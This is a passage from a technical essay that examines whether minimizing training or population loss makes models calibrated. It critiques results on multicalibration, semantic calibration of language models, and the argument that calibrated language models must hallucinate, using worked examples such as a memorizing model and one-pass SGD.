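The class contains a perfectly calibrated model, which predicts 50% everywhere and has a cross-entropy of 0.693 nats. Minimizing the loss instead selects the fitted line, which has a loss of about 0.424 but is not calibrated. Changing every fitted probability between 19% and 81% to 50%, and the rest to 0 or 1, could reduce the loss to 0.347, but no straight line gives those log-odds. Temperature scaling would not help either, because multiplying the log-odds by a constant gives another straight line, and the fitted line already has the lowest loss of any straight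 line.

More data cannot fix this miscalibration, because the fitted model already minimizes the population risk R over its class. Premise 2 holds for every perturbation in the class, but the class does not contain the perturbation that would restore calibration.

### Regularized training on a finite sample

The argument can also start from training risk. Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, study procedures that minimize R̂(f) + λ‖f‖² under squared loss, where the norm ‖f‖ measures the size or roughness of the function f. Let e be the amount by which the returned model's objective exceeds the minimum. They assume that every function in the class has a norm of at most 1, and that the class is closed under post-processing: if it contains f, it contains f + η(f) for every 1-Lipschitz η. Then

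smCE on the training sample ≤ √(λ + e).

Post-processing the returned model gives a model that is still in the class, so it can lower the objective by at most e. It can raise the penalty by at most λ, so it lowers the training risk by at most λ + e. By the inequality smCE² ≤ pGap, applied to the sample, the smooth calibration error on the sample is then at most √(λ + e). With λ = 0.0025 and perfect optimization (e = 0), this bound is 0.05.

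Passing to the population adds two terms. With probability at least 1 − δ,

smCE on the population ≤ √(λ + e) + 6𝓡 + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n),

where 𝓡 is now the Rademacher complexity of the models' predictions, not of their losses. The added terms do the work of the joining premise, and they inherit its problems. If a class can fit any pattern of labels, 𝓡 is ½ and the middle term is 3, while smooth calibration error never exceeds 1. For a network that can memorize random labels, the theorem could still guarantee calibration on the training sample, but it would guarantee nothing about new data.

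Closure under post-processing is also hard to satisfy. Fujisawa and Futami examine kernel methods, whose predictions are a constant plus a weighted sum of similarities between the new input and each training input. When the input is a single number and the similarity is the Laplace kernel e^(−|x − x′|), post-processing keeps a function in the space. When the input has two or more numbers, this fails in general. It also fails for the Gaussian kernel, whose functions are too smooth to have the corners that post-processing can create.

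Even in the favourable case, closure under post-processing conflicts with the limit on the norm. If a model's probabilities never exceed 50%, doubling them all is an allowed post-processing that also doubles the norm, so the set of all functions with norm up to 1 is not closed. This can be repaired for the one-dimensional Laplace kernel, because post-processing at most doubles the norm of the part that the penalty covers. If training minimizes over the whole space, the λ in the training bound becomes 3λ‖f‖², where f is the returned function. This term is small only if the norm of f is moderate.

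Fujisawa and Futami also derive how λ should vary with the sample size. A larger λ loosens the bound on training calibration but confines the solution to simpler functions. For the one-dimensional Laplace kernel, their complexity term is 30/√(nλ), so with the best λ the bound is about 11/n^(1/4). This bound is above 1 for 10,000 examples and about 0.11 for a hundred million. For kernels without closure, they prove a weaker bound, which with the best λ shrinks only as 1/n^(1/6).

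In their experiments on synthetic data with one input, calibration error fell as n grew. For squared loss, it was lowest at an intermediate λ. With cross-entropy and a very large λ, the model output the overall frequency of y = 1 for every input and was almost perfectly calibrated, like the rain forecaster.

The one-dimensional case is useful in practice because the single input can be another model's output. Fujisawa and Futami trained small networks on two image datasets, then used separate data to fit a kernel method that corrected the networks' predicted probabilities. More correction data gave lower calibration error. Because the networks were not trained on those data, the bound has to cover only the corrections, which form a far smaller class than the networks.

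### Corrections that need a larger network

A neural network of fixed size is not closed under post-processing either, but a slightly larger network can contain both the original and the correction. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, build a theorem on this. Multicalibration means calibration within many subgroups at once. For any function c(x, f(x)) that a network with k nodes can compute, with values between −1 and 1, it requires

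|E[c(x, f(x)) (y − f(x))]| ≤ γ.

If c is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, this limits how far the model's average prediction for the group can be from the group's true average, and the limit is tighter for larger groups.

The theorem concerns networks with n nodes whose population risk under squared loss is within ε of the lowest achievable with n nodes. For all but at most (k + 2)/α values of n, every such network is multicalibrated with γ = √(α + ε).

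The proof starts with a c that violates the condition, with an expectation β larger than √(α + ε) in absolute value. Adding βc to the network's output lowers its risk by at least β², by the same algebra as before. The corrected network needs k + 2 more nodes, so the lowest possible risk with n + k + 2 nodes is more than α below the lowest with n. The lowest possible risk starts at 1 or less, never rises as n grows, and cannot go below 0, so it can drop by more than α only a limited number of times. Counting these drops gives (k + 2)/α.

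For k = 100 and γ = 0.05 with perfect optimization, at most 40,800 sizes are exceptions, so a size n picked at random from the first million has at most about a 4% chance of being one. A small penalty on the number of nodes removes all the exceptions.

This avoids the problem with logistic regression, but it requires the network to come close to the lowest population risk of any network its size. That is a much stronger condition than having no easy improvement left. The multicalibration paper assumes unlimited data and computation, and warns in its closing discussion against concluding that fairness "comes for free".

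Błasiok and colleagues also describe how to extend the result to finite samples. If the sample is large enough for R̂ and R to be close for every network of size n, a network that minimizes R̂ nearly minimizes R, and the theorem applies. They call this step straightforward but unsatisfactory, because known generalization bounds are too loose for the networks people actually train. They think the theorem is more relevant when training passes through the data only once.

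### Language models and the meaning of an answer

A language model gives probabilities to strings of text, and many strings can express the same answer. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore sample many answers to a question, group those with the same meaning, and take the largest group's share of the samples as the model's confidence. The model is semantically calibrated if, among questions where this confidence is 70%, the most common answer is right 70% of the time.

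They explain such calibration by a chain of three steps, which do not all have the same support.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| If the model can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing, it can easily learn to adjust its confidence. | Proved for representing the adjustment, not for learning it |
| If the model can easily learn such adjustments, none of them lowers its test loss after pretraining. | Assumed |
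| If no such adjustment lowers the test loss, the model is semantically calibrated, and conversely. | Proved |

The last step extends the equivalence between calibration and local loss optimality to text. An adjustment multiplies the probability of every string in the largest group by e^τ and rescales the total to 1, where τ may depend on the confidence. For small adjustments, the slope of the expected cross-entropy is

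E[τ × (confidence − 1 if the most common answer is right, or 0 if it is wrong)].

This slope is zero for every choice of τ exactly when the accuracy at each level of confidence equals that confidence. Because cross-entropy is convex in the log-probabilities, a zero slope also means that no larger adjustment lowers the loss. For a model that is 70% confident and right 60% of the time, the best τ is about −0.44, which saves 0.023 nats per answer (not per token), the same amount calculated earlier for the forecaster.

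A language model writes one token at a time, so it would have to make this adjustment through its next-token probabilities. Nakkiran and colleagues show that the adjustment multiplies each token's probability by 1 + (e^τ − 1)g, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Here g is the probability that the answer will be in the largest group if that token comes next. With τ = −0.44, a token that guarantees an answer in the largest group gets a factor of 0.64, and one that rules it out gets a factor of 1. If these were the only two options, with probabilities of 70% and 30%, they would become 60% and 40%.

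If the network can already compute g, a small circuit on top of it can compute the new probabilities. For "What is the capital of France?" a model may well be able to compute g from the start, but for a long calculation it usually cannot determine its final answer until it has worked through the steps. The theorem shows that a slightly larger network could represent the adjustment, but not that gradient descent would find it.

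The argument depends mostly on its middle step. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that if a small fine-tuning of the model could easily learn every perturbation in a family, then after pretraining none of them lowers the loss. They mean test loss, so the assumption contains both the R̂ version of premise 2 and the joining premise. The ERM theorem they cite in support is the multicalibration theorem, which is about networks that nearly minimize population risk. It supports the idea that slightly larger networks can absorb corrections, but it does not show that training on a sample leaves no corrections to make.

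They expect the assumption to fail for full calibration, which would require the right probability for every possible meaning and not just the most common one. Full calibration corresponds to a family of perturbations too large to learn efficiently from samples. Restricting the assumption to easily learned families makes the joining premise more plausible because it has fewer perturbations to cover.

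Nakkiran and colleagues also give a reason to expect low test loss. Developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises, while developers of image classifiers often continue as long as the error rate falls, even if the test loss is rising. Early stopping picks the model with the lowest held-out loss among those that training passes through. Correcting that model's confidence may produce a model outside this set, so it could still lower the loss, although early stopping does avoid the overconfidence that builds up late in training.

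### The semantic calibration experiments

The chain predicts that base models, which have had only pretraining, are calibrated when they answer directly. It makes no prediction for models trained further with other objectives, or for models that reason at length before answering. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in more than 650 evaluations of models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two mathematics datasets, grade-school-level GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2, and two factual datasets, TriviaQA and SimpleQA.

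Each prompt included five worked examples in one of three styles: a short answer, a full sentence, or, for mathematics only, a chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. For each question, 50 answers were sampled from the model's probabilities, then grouped by matching final results or by using another language model. The experiments used up to 10,000 questions per dataset.

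Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and which of the two they used made little difference. Models with a billion parameters or fewer were about as well calibrated as the largest.

Many instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests, were overconfident. In one comparison of three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the base version and a version fine-tuned on example answers with cross-entropy were better calibrated than a version trained further with direct preference optimization. That method trains a model to favour the answers people prefer and does not use a proper loss. The result fits the theory, but it comes from only one base model, and the theory does not imply that other objectives must destroy calibration.

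Base models were underconfident in mathematics when they used chain of thought. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, but it often made up well under 100% of the samples. The same models were calibrated on the same datasets when they answered immediately, so the subject matter did not cause the underconfidence.

Nakkiran and colleagues also measured how easily a model can predict its own answers. They fine-tuned five Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights. Each model was trained to state immediately the final answer it would have reached in each of the three styles, right or wrong, and was tested on 2,000 other GSM8K questions. The models that predicted their answers well were also well calibrated. Prediction and calibration were both poor in the chain-of-thought cases and for the smallest model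 answering in sentences. These results comprise only 15 points from one model family and one dataset, and the contrast between chain of thought and direct answers accounts for much of the pattern.

Because the last step of the chain is a theorem, measuring calibration also measures local loss optimality. If a base model is well calibrated on trivia questions, for whatever reason, no adjustment of its confidence would reduce its loss on those questions by much. The measurement has limited resolution. Nakkiran and colleagues smoothed their calibration error over a width of 0.05, so a reported error of 0.02 is compatible with a distance of up to 0.07 from perfect calibration. If a model uniformly overstated its confidence by seven percentage points, correcting this would reduce squared loss by about 0.005.

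The experiments say less about why so little improvement remains. Pretraining may exhaust every easily learned improvement in test loss, as the chain assumes. But the results would look the same if it exhausted only this family, or if calibration came from something else that direct answers have and chains of thought lack. The agreement also concerns one kind of perturbation, so it gives little support to the general claim that training leaves no easy improvement of any kind. Nor do the evaluations compare test loss with training loss, so they cannot separate successful optimization from a small generalization gap. (A later section describes experiments that measure calibration on both training and test data.)

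The miscalibrated base models would give a sharper test. The equivalence theorem implies that some adjustment of confidence would lower their loss on the chain-of-thought questions, and the assumption implies that the model cannot easily learn that adjustment. The LoRA experiment is only indirect evidence about this, because it trained models to reproduce their own answers and never used the correct ones. One could test the assumption directly by training a small adapter on correct answers to adjust the confidence, then measuring the loss on new questions. If the loss fell easily, pretraining would have missed an easily learned improvement, contrary to the argument.

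## The argument that calibrated language models must hallucinate

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement from a language model, such as an invented date of birth. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining leads to hallucinations even if the training text contains no errors. Their argument has three premises:

1. A model's error rate is at least a certain quantity minus its miscalibration, δ.
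2. For facts that follow no pattern, that quantity is about the share of training facts that appear only once.
3. Pretraining makes δ small.

The first two are theorems, but the third depends on a step from training risk to population risk. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved earlier versions of the first two that did not include prompts or the option of answering "I don't know".

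### The error bound

Let X be a finite set of plausible strings, divided into valid strings V and errors E. The training strings are independent draws from a distribution p that assigns probability zero to every error. The model is another distribution p̂ over X, and its error rate is err = p̂(E), the probability that it generates an error.

The proof relates generating strings to classifying them. Draw a string from p half the time and a uniformly random error the other half, and ask whether the string is valid. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this task by counting x as valid when p̂(x) > 1/|E|. Let err_iiv be the error rate of that classifier (the letters stand for "Is-It-Valid"), and let A be the set of all strings above the threshold, valid or not. Then

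err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ, where δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|.

Above the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are the errors it accepts. Each adds 1/(2|E|) to err_iiv and more than 1/|E| to err, so these strings contribute at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. Below the threshold, in the set B, the mistakes are the valid strings the classifier rejects, and they contribute p(B)/2 to err_iiv. The model generates a string from B with probability at least p(B) − δ. Valid strings account for at most |V|/|E| of this probability, because the model gives each one probability at most 1/|E|, and errors account for the rest. Adding the two parts gives the bound.

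The proof assumes nothing about where p̂ comes from, so the inequality holds for every model. It needs δ only when the model gives A too much probability, because any probability missing from A goes to B.

Kalai and colleagues describe a model that never errs because it combines a database of answers with a calculator and otherwise outputs "I don't know". The bound implies that δ for such a model is at least 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E|. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for calibrated base models.

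The term δ disappears when a model has no way to abstain. If every prompt has exactly one valid response and at least C possible responses, Kalai and colleagues prove that err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C)·opt, where opt is the lowest classification error in the model's class. For example, a trigram model predicts each word from the previous two. Suppose it must complete both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". Its prediction depends only on the words "out of", so it is wrong at least half the time, however it is trained.

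### The rescaling derivation

The case for a small δ uses one perturbation. Multiply the probability of every string in A by a factor s, leave the other strings alone, and divide by Z = 1 + (s − 1)p̂(A) so that the total is 1 again. The set A stays fixed while s varies. Writing L for population cross-entropy, the expected value of −ln p̂(x) over strings from p, we get

L(p̂ₛ) = L(p̂) − p(A) ln s + ln(1 + (s − 1)p̂(A)).

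The derivative with respect to s is −p(A)/s + p̂(A)/(1 + (s − 1)p̂(A)). At s = 1 it equals p̂(A) − p(A), which has magnitude δ. If the model gives A too much probability, a factor slightly below 1 lowers the loss. The best factor gives A the probability p(A), and by Pinsker's inequality this lowers L by at least 2δ². For a model with δ = 0.1, this factor would lower the loss by at least 0.02 nats per string.

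Kalai and colleagues conclude that local optimization should make δ small in any class of models that can approximate this rescaling. This is the argument from local loss optimality again, with a single perturbation. For the average loss on n training strings, the same calculation gives a slope of p̂(A) − pₙ(A), where pₙ(A) is the fraction of training strings that lie in A. Write δ̂ for its magnitude. Training that leaves no gain from rescaling makes δ̂ zero, and

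δ ≤ δ̂ + |pₙ(A) − p(A)|.

By Hoeffding's inequality, the last term would be small if A were fixed before the sample was drawn. But A depends on the model, which depends on the sample, so the term can be large, as it is for Vapnik and Chervonenkis's union of tiny intervals.

### A model that memorizes its training strings

In a simple example, not from Kalai and colleagues, δ and δ̂ move in opposite directions. The model gives its training strings a total probability of 1 − ε, divided in proportion to how often each appeared, and spreads ε evenly over all other strings in X. Suppose the missing mass M, the probability that the next string from p is absent from the training sample, is 0.2.

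The training strings make up the set A only if a string that appeared once has probability above the threshold. That probability is (1 − ε)/n, so this requires |E| > n/(1 − ε). For ε up to 0.2, more than 1.25 possible errors per training string is enough. The unseen strings fall below the threshold without any further assumption, because there are at least |E| of them and each gets at most ε/|E|. If errors also vastly outnumber valid strings, nearly all of ε falls on errors, and err is about ε.

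Apart from constants, the training loss is −ln(1 − ε) and the population loss is −0.8 ln(1 − ε) − 0.2 ln ε. Increasing ε from 0.05 to 0.10 raises the training loss by ln(0.95/0.90), or about 0.054 nats, but lowers the population loss by 0.2 ln 2 − 0.8 × 0.054, or about 0.095 nats. This change is the rescaling in the derivation, with s = 9/19.

| ε | Training loss above its minimum | Population loss above its minimum | δ̂ | δ | Error rate |
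|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Infinite | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.051 | 0.140 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.105 | 0.044 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | 0.223 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

Training drives ε to 0 and δ to 0.2, while population risk is lowest at ε = 0.2 and δ = 0. The model at ε = 0 minimizes training risk among all distributions over X. It reproduces its training text and makes no errors, but it is miscalibrated.

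The error bound holds in every row. The classifier errs only by rejecting valid strings that were not in the sample, so 2·err_iiv is 0.2, and subtracting δ = 0.2 − ε leaves ε. The bound is almost exact here, but it does not determine which row training ends up in.

Real networks may be unable to reach ε = 0, because raising the probability of a training string usually raises that of similar unseen strings too. Pretraining on each document only once also gives less opportunity to memorize, as the next section discusses. But the example shows that minimizing cross-entropy on a sample does not guarantee a small δ when the model class can represent the rescaling.

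### Good–Turing and facts seen once

The missing mass M depends on p, so nobody can compute it directly. The Good–Turing estimate of M, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953, is the fraction of the sample made up of strings that appear exactly once. If 2,000 of 10,000 training strings appear exactly once, the estimate is 0.2.

This works because the estimate in effect removes each training string in turn and checks whether the other n − 1 contain it. If they do not, the string appeared exactly once. The probability of this is the expected missing mass after n − 1 draws, Σ p(x)(1 − p(x))ⁿ⁻¹. After n draws the expected missing mass is Σ p(x)(1 − p(x))ⁿ, which is smaller by at most 1/n.

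Both the estimate and the missing mass concentrate around their expectations. Replacing one training string changes the estimate by at most 2/n, so McDiarmid's inequality applies to it, and similar inequalities cover the missing mass. Kalai and colleagues combine these results to show that with probability at least 1 − γ,

|M − estimate| ≤ 1/n + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ)/n).

For every distribution p, the error is at most 0.051 for 10,000 strings and 0.005 for a million, with 95% confidence. This bound doesn't require a union bound over models, because neither M nor the estimate depends on a model.

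Kalai and Vempala use the Good–Turing estimate to construct a calibrated learner, which gives unseen facts a total probability equal to the estimate and spreads the rest evenly over the facts in the training sample. With 10,000 training facts and 95% confidence, its miscalibration is at most 0.063, and its hallucination rate never exceeds the estimate. In the memorizing example, the same rule would set ε close to 0.2, which would raise the training loss to about 0.22 nats above the minimum. The sample therefore contains enough information to make δ small, but minimizing the training loss does not use it.

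The theorem on arbitrary facts brings Good–Turing into the error bound. Each prompt, such as a question about someone's birthday, has one correct answer, drawn at random and independently of the answers to all other prompts. The training text gives either that answer or "I don't know". The singleton rate, sr, is the number of prompts that appear exactly once with an answer, divided by the number N of training examples. With probability at least 99%, any learning procedure returns a model with

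err ≥ sr − 2/K − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where K is the smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt.

The proof uses the fact that the model cannot depend on answers missing from its training data, so we can imagine choosing those answers at random after training. The classifier does no better than chance on average on prompts whose answers are missing, so 2·err_iiv is at least about as large as the missing mass. Here the missing mass is the probability that the next example answers a prompt that the training data never answered. The singleton rate estimates that probability.

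Suppose 20% of training examples are birthdays that appear once. Each person has 364 wrong dates, so with 100 million examples the bound is about 0.18 − δ. With 10,000 examples, the third term alone is 0.90, so the bound gives no information. Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model whose error rate exceeds the singleton rate by at most 13/√N, so a much higher general lower bound is impossible.

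Good–Turing estimates the population's missing mass from the sample, but δ in this theorem is still a population quantity. Suppose the training text always gives an answer, and two models have memorized those answers. On prompts it has never seen, one model guesses a date at random and the other says "I don't know". Their training losses are equal, because unseen prompts do not contribute to the training loss. The model that guesses has δ near zero and errs on almost all of the missing mass, while the other never errs and has δ equal to the missing mass.

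### Measuring δ

Kalai and colleagues write that an auditor can easily estimate δ by comparing the share of training samples above the threshold with the share of the model's own generations above it. Their notation treats the training samples as draws from p. The comparison would estimate δ if the samples were fresh draws from p, but with the strings the model was trained on, it estimates δ̂.

In the memorizing example with ε = 0, all the training strings and all the generations are above the threshold. An auditor who used the training strings would report zero, although δ is 0.2. At ε = 0.2, the same auditor would report 0.2, although δ is zero. In both cases, about 80% of fresh strings from p are above the threshold, so an auditor who used those instead would get the correct δ.

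Fresh strings also simplify the statistics, because the model, and therefore A, is fixed before anyone draws them. By Hoeffding's inequality, the estimate from 10,000 fresh strings and 10,000 generations is within about 0.03 of δ with 95% confidence. It is harder in practice to choose the set of plausible errors, whose size determines the threshold, and to add up the probabilities of different strings that state the same fact.

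The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), keeps both the rescaling argument and the auditor's test on training samples. It adds that maximum-likelihood estimation has been shown to lead to calibration, citing Błasiok and colleagues. But their theorems are about population loss, and in the memorizing example maximum likelihood on the sample gives ε = 0.

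### Evidence that pretraining makes δ small

Kalai and colleagues anticipate the memorizing model, pointing out that a model which repeats random training text makes no errors but fails at density estimation, the task of matching p. They are right, as the infinite population loss at ε = 0 confirms. But the failure appears only in the population loss, and this model has the lowest training loss. Their reply therefore assumes that pretraining succeeds at density estimation, which is a claim about how well it generalizes.

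Even a good density estimator can have a large δ. At ε = 0.05 the memorizing model has δ = 0.15, yet its population loss is only 0.14 nats per string above the minimum. If each string is a document of 1,000 tokens, that is 0.00014 nats per token. Kalai and Vempala give a more extreme case, a model that outputs the word "yay" 99% of the time and otherwise generates text from an ordinary language model. It hallucinates less than 1% of the time, and its loss per document is at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats, above the ordinary model's. They take this to show that good log-likelihood may not force a model to hallucinate. For δ to be small, no rescaling of A can lower the population loss by much.

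Measurements of real models are better evidence. Kalai and colleagues reprint a figure from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 that compares the model's confidence with its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and much less so afterwards. If the questions were new to the model, this is a population measurement and doesn't depend on an inference from training loss. It supports the view that pretraining with cross-entropy produces calibrated predictions.

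The test gives only indirect evidence about δ. Its possible responses were the letters A to D, and Kalai and Vempala note that calibration on these differs from the calibration of generated text that their theorem requires. A model can give accurate probabilities to four letters and still put too little probability on facts it has never seen. The tests by Nakkiran and colleagues cover many more base models, but they too measure confidence in answers to given questions.

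### Miao and Kearns's experiments

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on data drawn from a distribution p that they controlled, so they could compute miscalibration against the population. They used Kalai and Vempala's measure, which groups strings that the model gives similar probabilities, averages p within each group, and takes the total variation distance between the averaged distribution and the model's. Miao and Kearns use "monofact rate" to mean the share of training facts that appear only once.

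Miao and Kearns first experimented with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before. The facts were lists of six items from a film database: actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. They repeated each fact a random number of times, drawn from a Pareto distribution, and varied its shape to change the monofact rate. They trained each model on 10,000 statements and had it generate 10,000 more. As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%.

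Miscalibration rose along with the monofact rate, which matters for the third premise. If nearly every fact appears once and the model hallucinates half the time, Kalai and Vempala's bound implies a miscalibration of nearly one half. A bigram model fitted by counting is the maximum-likelihood model in its class, so here the lowest training loss possible in that class came with poor calibration on the population. The finite sample may not be the only cause, because a bigram model cannot freely rescale the probabilities of whole statements and so might be miscalibrated even with unlimited data.

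Miao and Kearns then raised miscalibration while holding the monofact rate fixed. In the bigram models, they counted the word pairs in some training statements twice. Doing this for 312 statements, about 6% of the corpus, halved hallucination in some cases. Doing it for every statement had no effect, because doubling all the counts leaves the probabilities unchanged.

They repeated the test on four neural language models, fine-tuned on 10,000 invented biographies with seven attributes each. In one run, with a monofact rate of 27.65%, they trained T5-small normally for two-thirds of the steps and then repeated 5% of the examples ten times. Miscalibration rose, and hallucination fell by roughly 40%. Accuracy on prompted recall stayed about the same, whereas without the repetition it kept improving slowly.

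Repetition late in training also reduced hallucination in T5-large but increased it in GPT2-medium and GPT2-large, where repetition early in training reduced it by 8–10%. These results don't conflict with the theorem, which gives only a lower bound and so allows hallucination and miscalibration to rise together. The experiments show that moving probability towards familiar facts can reduce hallucination, as lowering ε does in the memorizing example, but they don't show that ordinary pretraining of a large model ends with a small δ.

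Miao and Kearns also propose a version of the bound for when p is unknown. It replaces population miscalibration with a divergence between the model and the training sample, plus a term for sampling error. That term comes from an inequality for groups fixed in advance, but here the trained model determines the groups. A model that reproduces its training strings at their observed frequencies has a divergence of zero and never hallucinates, even if 20% of its facts appeared once. Yet with a large sample, the bound implies that this model hallucinates nearly 20% of the time. The bound therefore needs either strings that were not used in training or an assumption that rules out such models.

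### Probability on unseen strings

Das and Srivastava (2026), replying in *Innovation*, remove calibration from the theorem. They define a model's innovation rate as the total probability it gives to strings outside its training data, which is ε in the memorizing example. They keep two of Kalai and Vempala's assumptions: true statements are rare among plausible ones, and the training data give no reason to think one unseen statement more likely to be true than another.

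Under these assumptions, most of the probability a model gives to unseen strings must fall on false ones. If at most one unseen string in a thousand can be true, then with 95% probability the hallucination rate is at least 98% of the innovation rate. This is because each unseen string has at most a 0.1% chance of being true, so on average at most 0.1% of the innovation falls on true strings. By Markov's inequality, the chance that this share exceeds 2% is then at most 5%. Das and Srivastava also show that a perfectly calibrated model must innovate whenever there is any missing mass.

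The innovation rate depends only on the model and its training data, so someone who has both can estimate it without fresh strings from p. The remaining question is how much innovation results from training. In the memorizing example, training loss is lowest when there is no innovation, and population loss is lowest when the innovation rate equals the missing mass. A theorem that takes the innovation rate as given can be proved without determining which of these a real training run approaches.

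Das and Srivastava tested the connection on models that predict each word from the one to six words before it, trained on 2,350 customer reviews. People and four language models judged whether generated texts could be reviews, and the share of texts they rejected closely tracked the innovation rate. The test measures coherence more than truth, and the models are very small. Das and Srivastava say it is unclear whether the relationship holds for modern language models. They also point out that feedback on a model's outputs could reduce hallucination without reducing innovation, because it adds information about truth that the training strings lack.

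Other researchers have continued to use the original bound. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) notes that the bound lets people estimate hallucination rates from simple statistics of the training data, provided that the model is sufficiently well calibrated. The monofact rate is one such statistic. Checking whether the model is sufficiently well calibrated requires strings that it has not been trained on.

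## Fresh data, repeated data and held-out data

Until training adjusts the model to an example, that example is equivalent to a fresh draw from D. A procedure that uses each example only once can therefore minimize population risk directly, at least in part.

### The first pass

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basis of most neural network training, takes one example or a small batch, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters θ, and moves θ a short way in the opposite direction. With step size η, the update on example zₜ is

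θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇ℓ(θₜ, zₜ).

During the first pass, θₜ depends only on the examples before zₜ. If the examples are independent, zₜ is a fresh draw from D even given θₜ, so for ordinary losses

E[∇ℓ(θₜ, zₜ) | θₜ] = ∇R(θₜ).

The gradient on an unused example is thus an unbiased estimate of the population gradient.

For convex losses, a guarantee about R follows in a few lines. Let θ* minimize R, let training start within distance 1 of it, and suppose that no gradient is longer than 1. Then

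‖θₜ₊₁ − θ*‖² ≤ ‖θₜ − θ*‖² − 2η∇ℓ(θₜ, zₜ)·(θₜ − θ*) + η².

The gradient is unbiased, so we can replace ∇ℓ with ∇R after taking expectations. By convexity, ∇R(θₜ)·(θₜ − θ*) is at least R(θₜ) − R(θ*). Summing over n steps shows that the average of the θₜ has an expected excess population risk of at most 1/(2ηn) + η/2, which is 1/√n when η = 1/√n. For 10,000 examples, this bound is 0.01, regardless of the number of parameters.

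This proof uses neither R̂ nor a bound over a class. The generalization gap can even be large. *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni, 2025) shows that one-pass SGD with this step size can return a model whose training risk is far above its population risk, however many examples there are. So a bound on the gap could not have explained why the procedure works.

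In a single pass over the data, each example's loss, measured just before the step that uses it, has expected value R(θₜ). A "training loss" curve plotted from these losses therefore tracks the population risk of the successive models, and differs from the final model's R̂.

### The second pass

Suppose SGD has processed ten tosses of a fair coin, seven of them heads, with steps that keep its estimate q at the running average, so q = 0.7. Under squared loss, the gradient on a toss y (1 for heads, 0 for tails) is 2(q − y). The gradient averages 2(0.7 − 0.5) = 0.4 on an eleventh toss, so the next step lowers q on average. It averages 2(0.7 − 0.7) = 0 on a toss picked at random from the same ten, so the step leaves q unchanged on average.

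In general, the gradient on a randomly chosen training example equals ∇R̂(θ) on average. According to a footnote in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning*, SGD that draws examples without replacement can count as optimizing R only until the training set runs out, after which the standard analysis no longer applies.

For the memorizing model in the previous section, the average gradients on fresh and repeated strings have opposite signs at ε = 0.10. The derivative of the loss with respect to ε is 1/0.9 = 1.11 on a string the model has seen and −1/0.1 = −10 on one it has not. A fresh string is unseen with probability 0.2, so the average derivative is 0.8 × 1.11 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.11, and SGD raises ε. A repeated string has always been seen, so the derivative is +1.11, and SGD lowers ε towards pure memorization.

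Reading each example only once does not by itself prevent memorization. A program can copy every string into a table as it reads and finish a single pass with ε = 0. The convex guarantee depends on small steps as well as fresh examples.

Vansover-Hager and colleagues prove how much damage a second pass can do. From the end of the second pass onward, the worst-case excess population risk after T steps in total is of order

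1/(ηT) + η√T.

With η = 1/√n and T = 2n, the second term is a constant. The step size that is best for one pass can therefore give, after a second pass, an excess risk that does not shrink as n grows. The construction has several hundred times more parameters than examples. Some minimizers of R̂ have high population risk, and a small extra term in the loss moves θ towards one of them. This requires θ to contain information about the whole sample, which it does only after the first pass.

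Much smaller steps avoid the problem. With n passes and η = n^(−3/2), both terms are again of order 1/√n. The theorem also concerns the worst case among convex losses that need not be smooth, and Vansover-Hager and colleagues leave the smooth case open. The theorem shows that the first-pass guarantee does not extend to the second pass, but not that a second pass usually hurts.

### What one pass leaves undone

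Even if training never repeats an example, an unbiased gradient doesn't establish premise 2 for R.

Noise from individual examples is one obstacle. Suppose each toss of a fair coin moves q a tenth of the way towards the result. However long this continues, q stays scattered around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.11. Its expected excess risk under squared loss is 0.013, which is more than the 0.01 that results from overstating every confidence by ten points. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* calls the neighbourhood of the minimum a "region of confusion", where a step on one example may well lead away from the minimum. Shrinking the steps over time removes the scatter but slows the rest of learning.

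Training on fresh data also stops when the data run out, even if the model could still improve. After a million examples, the convex bound still allows an excess risk of 0.001, which is enough for an overstatement of three percentage points on every claim or ten points on a tenth of all claims. Rare flaws get the least correction, because a kind of question that makes up one example in 100,000 produces only about ten of the million gradients. For neural networks, whose losses are not convex, following the population gradient leads at best towards a point where that gradient is zero, which may be far from the minimum.

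*Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* considers a training set that consists of ten copies of a smaller one, so one pass over the large set uses each distinct example ten times. Web text also contains many copies, so a single pass over it may be several passes over some documents. How much this matters depends on why the copies exist. Memorizing a famous quotation lowers R because the quotation will also appear in new text, but a page that a faulty scraper saved fifty times will not, so memorizing it does not lower R.

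### Calibration on training and test images

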